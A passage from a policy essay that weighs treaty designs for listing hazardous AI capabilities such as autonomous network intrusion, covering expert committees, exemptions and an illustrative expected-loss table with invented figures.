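The treaty would also lead companies and governments to present economic objections as scientific ones. A company barred from arguing that its model was useful would argue instead that the router error and the absence of human defenders made AISI's test worthless. Because those criticisms are reasonable, it would be hard to tell a sincere sceptic from a government protecting an industry. Officials might put off the finding, as the FDA did with the food dye Red No. 3.

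### Putting benefits among the listing criteria

Part of the value of a cyber capability is the safety it provides. If a model enabled 100 new break-ins a year but helped defenders prevent 1,000, withdrawing it would leave networks less safe. A single committee assessing both hazard and economic value would also be quicker than two separate committees.

In December 2026, such a committee could easily decline to list autonomous intrusion. It could cite the thousand Linux patches and the lack of any known catastrophe, and conclude that, on balance, the criteria were not met. As under Article 7 of the AI Act, readers could not tell whether the members doubted the danger or thought the benefits outweighed it. When a stronger model appeared a few months later, nobody would know whether better evidence of danger could change the result.

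The committee could keep most of the advantage by counting only effects on security. Break-ins that a model prevents would then belong in the hazard assessment, while its developer's revenue and the time it saves programmers would not.

### Adding a second expert stage

Economists and security engineers should test claims about benefits before governments rely on them. They could investigate how many of the thousand patches would have been made anyway, whether approved users could have found the same flaws with restricted access, and which countries would gain or lose from a listing. If they concluded that a ban was too expensive, the finding of hazard would still stand, as it did for bisphenol A in till receipts.

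The drawback of a second committee is the time it takes. If it began work on intrusion in December 2026 and took as long as the EU's economic committee took after the hazard finding on PFAS, it would report in August 2027. By then a downloadable model might already have the capability. The second committee could start work alongside the first, as the ozone treaty's panels do, and a temporary listing could apply until it finished. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes similar emergency changes, but their 30 days would be too short for a proper study.

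The second committee would also depend on AI companies for its figures, much as the Stockholm committee depends on industry for information about uses. And governments might reject even a careful study, for the reasons Finke gives for distrusting an expert council. This is less of a problem if the experts report the effects separately and leave governments to decide how much each matters.

### Listing on hazard and adjusting the obligations

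If benefits cannot affect the listing, the committee can act quickly and admit the limits of its evidence. It could list autonomous intrusion in December 2026 and state that AISI had tested it without safeguards or human defenders. Governments would then decide what the listing required. They might continue the ban on general release and make developers protect such models against theft, check who was using them and report incidents. Security teams could apply for an exemption to use the capability on networks they were allowed to test. Each exemption could last six months, and to renew it users would have to show that there was still no safer tool that was good enough.

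Second-stage experts could still advise on these terms, but a favourable report would not take the capability off the list. If GPT-6.2 Astra proved extremely valuable to hospitals, they could get access sooner or on easier conditions, without anyone having to deny that the model can break into a network.

Exemptions are the weak point. Parties to the Stockholm Convention have requested many exemptions "just in case", and almost any software company could claim to be testing its own security. A leaked model would also do more damage than most leaked chemicals. A factory that keeps using a small amount of a solvent can release only that amount, but a thief who copies an exempt model can run it as often as computing power allows and share it with others. An exemption therefore needs to depend on how securely the user or developer keeps the model, as well as on how much good it does.

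Governments may also refuse to list a capability because they doubt that later decisions will be lenient. Chrysotile exporters have resisted its listing under the Rotterdam Convention, even though listing would not ban it. An AI treaty with this design would need to allow listing by majority vote, and would probably need a right to opt out so that the leading AI countries would join.

For network intrusion, listing on hazard alone is the best of the four designs, because the capability is dangerous enough to justify immediate controls and defenders have a good case for continued access. A total ban makes more sense for capabilities that have little lawful use and could cause irreversible harm from a single leak. Negotiators could write such a ban into the obligations for particular listings without changing the procedure.

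### An illustrative calculation

The following figures are invented and are not estimates of any real system's danger. Suppose a capability brings benefits worth $50 billion a year, and misuse could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected yearly loss is the yearly probability of the catastrophe multiplied by its cost. Safeguards would cost $5 billion a year and reduce the probability by 90 percent.

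| Yearly probability without safeguards | Expected loss | Net value with no listing | Net value with a ban | Net value with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $40 billion | $0 | $44 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | –$50 billion | $0 | $35 billion |

If the only choice is between a ban and no listing, no listing is better at a probability of 0.1 percent, where the benefits exceed the expected loss by $40 billion, and a ban is better at 1 percent, where the benefits fall short by $50 billion. The benefits equal the expected loss at 0.5 percent.

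Experts could not tell from experience which probability was right. If the annual probability of a catastrophe stayed constant, the chance of ten years without one would be about 99 percent at an annual probability of 0.1 percent and about 90 percent at 1 percent. Experts would have to rely on tests, comparisons and judgement, and their reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of ten.

A committee that combined the stages could therefore decide for or against a ban without misstating any economic figure. A member who wanted to protect the industry would only have to argue for a probability near the bottom of the range, and one who wanted a ban could argue for the top. If the committee published only its decision, nobody else could see that the decision depended on which probability it chose. With separate stages, the hazard experts would publish the range of 0.1 to 1 percent, and the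 economists would report that a ban is worthwhile only above 0.5 percent. Governments would still have to decide under uncertainty, but they would know that they disagreed about whether the probability was above 0.5 percent.

The last column supports listing on hazard and adjusting the obligations, because safeguards are better than both a ban and no listing at either probability. With the other figures unchanged, this holds only if safeguards prevent more than 55 percent of the expected loss. AISI's December results do not show whether real safeguards would achieve that, because the models were tested with their safeguards switched off.

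The size of the catastrophe also matters. Someone who thinks misuse could cause human extinction would put the loss far above $10 trillion. If the loss were $1,000 trillion, safeguards that worked 90 percent of the time would still leave an expected loss of $100 billion a year at the lower probability, and a ban would be the better choice.
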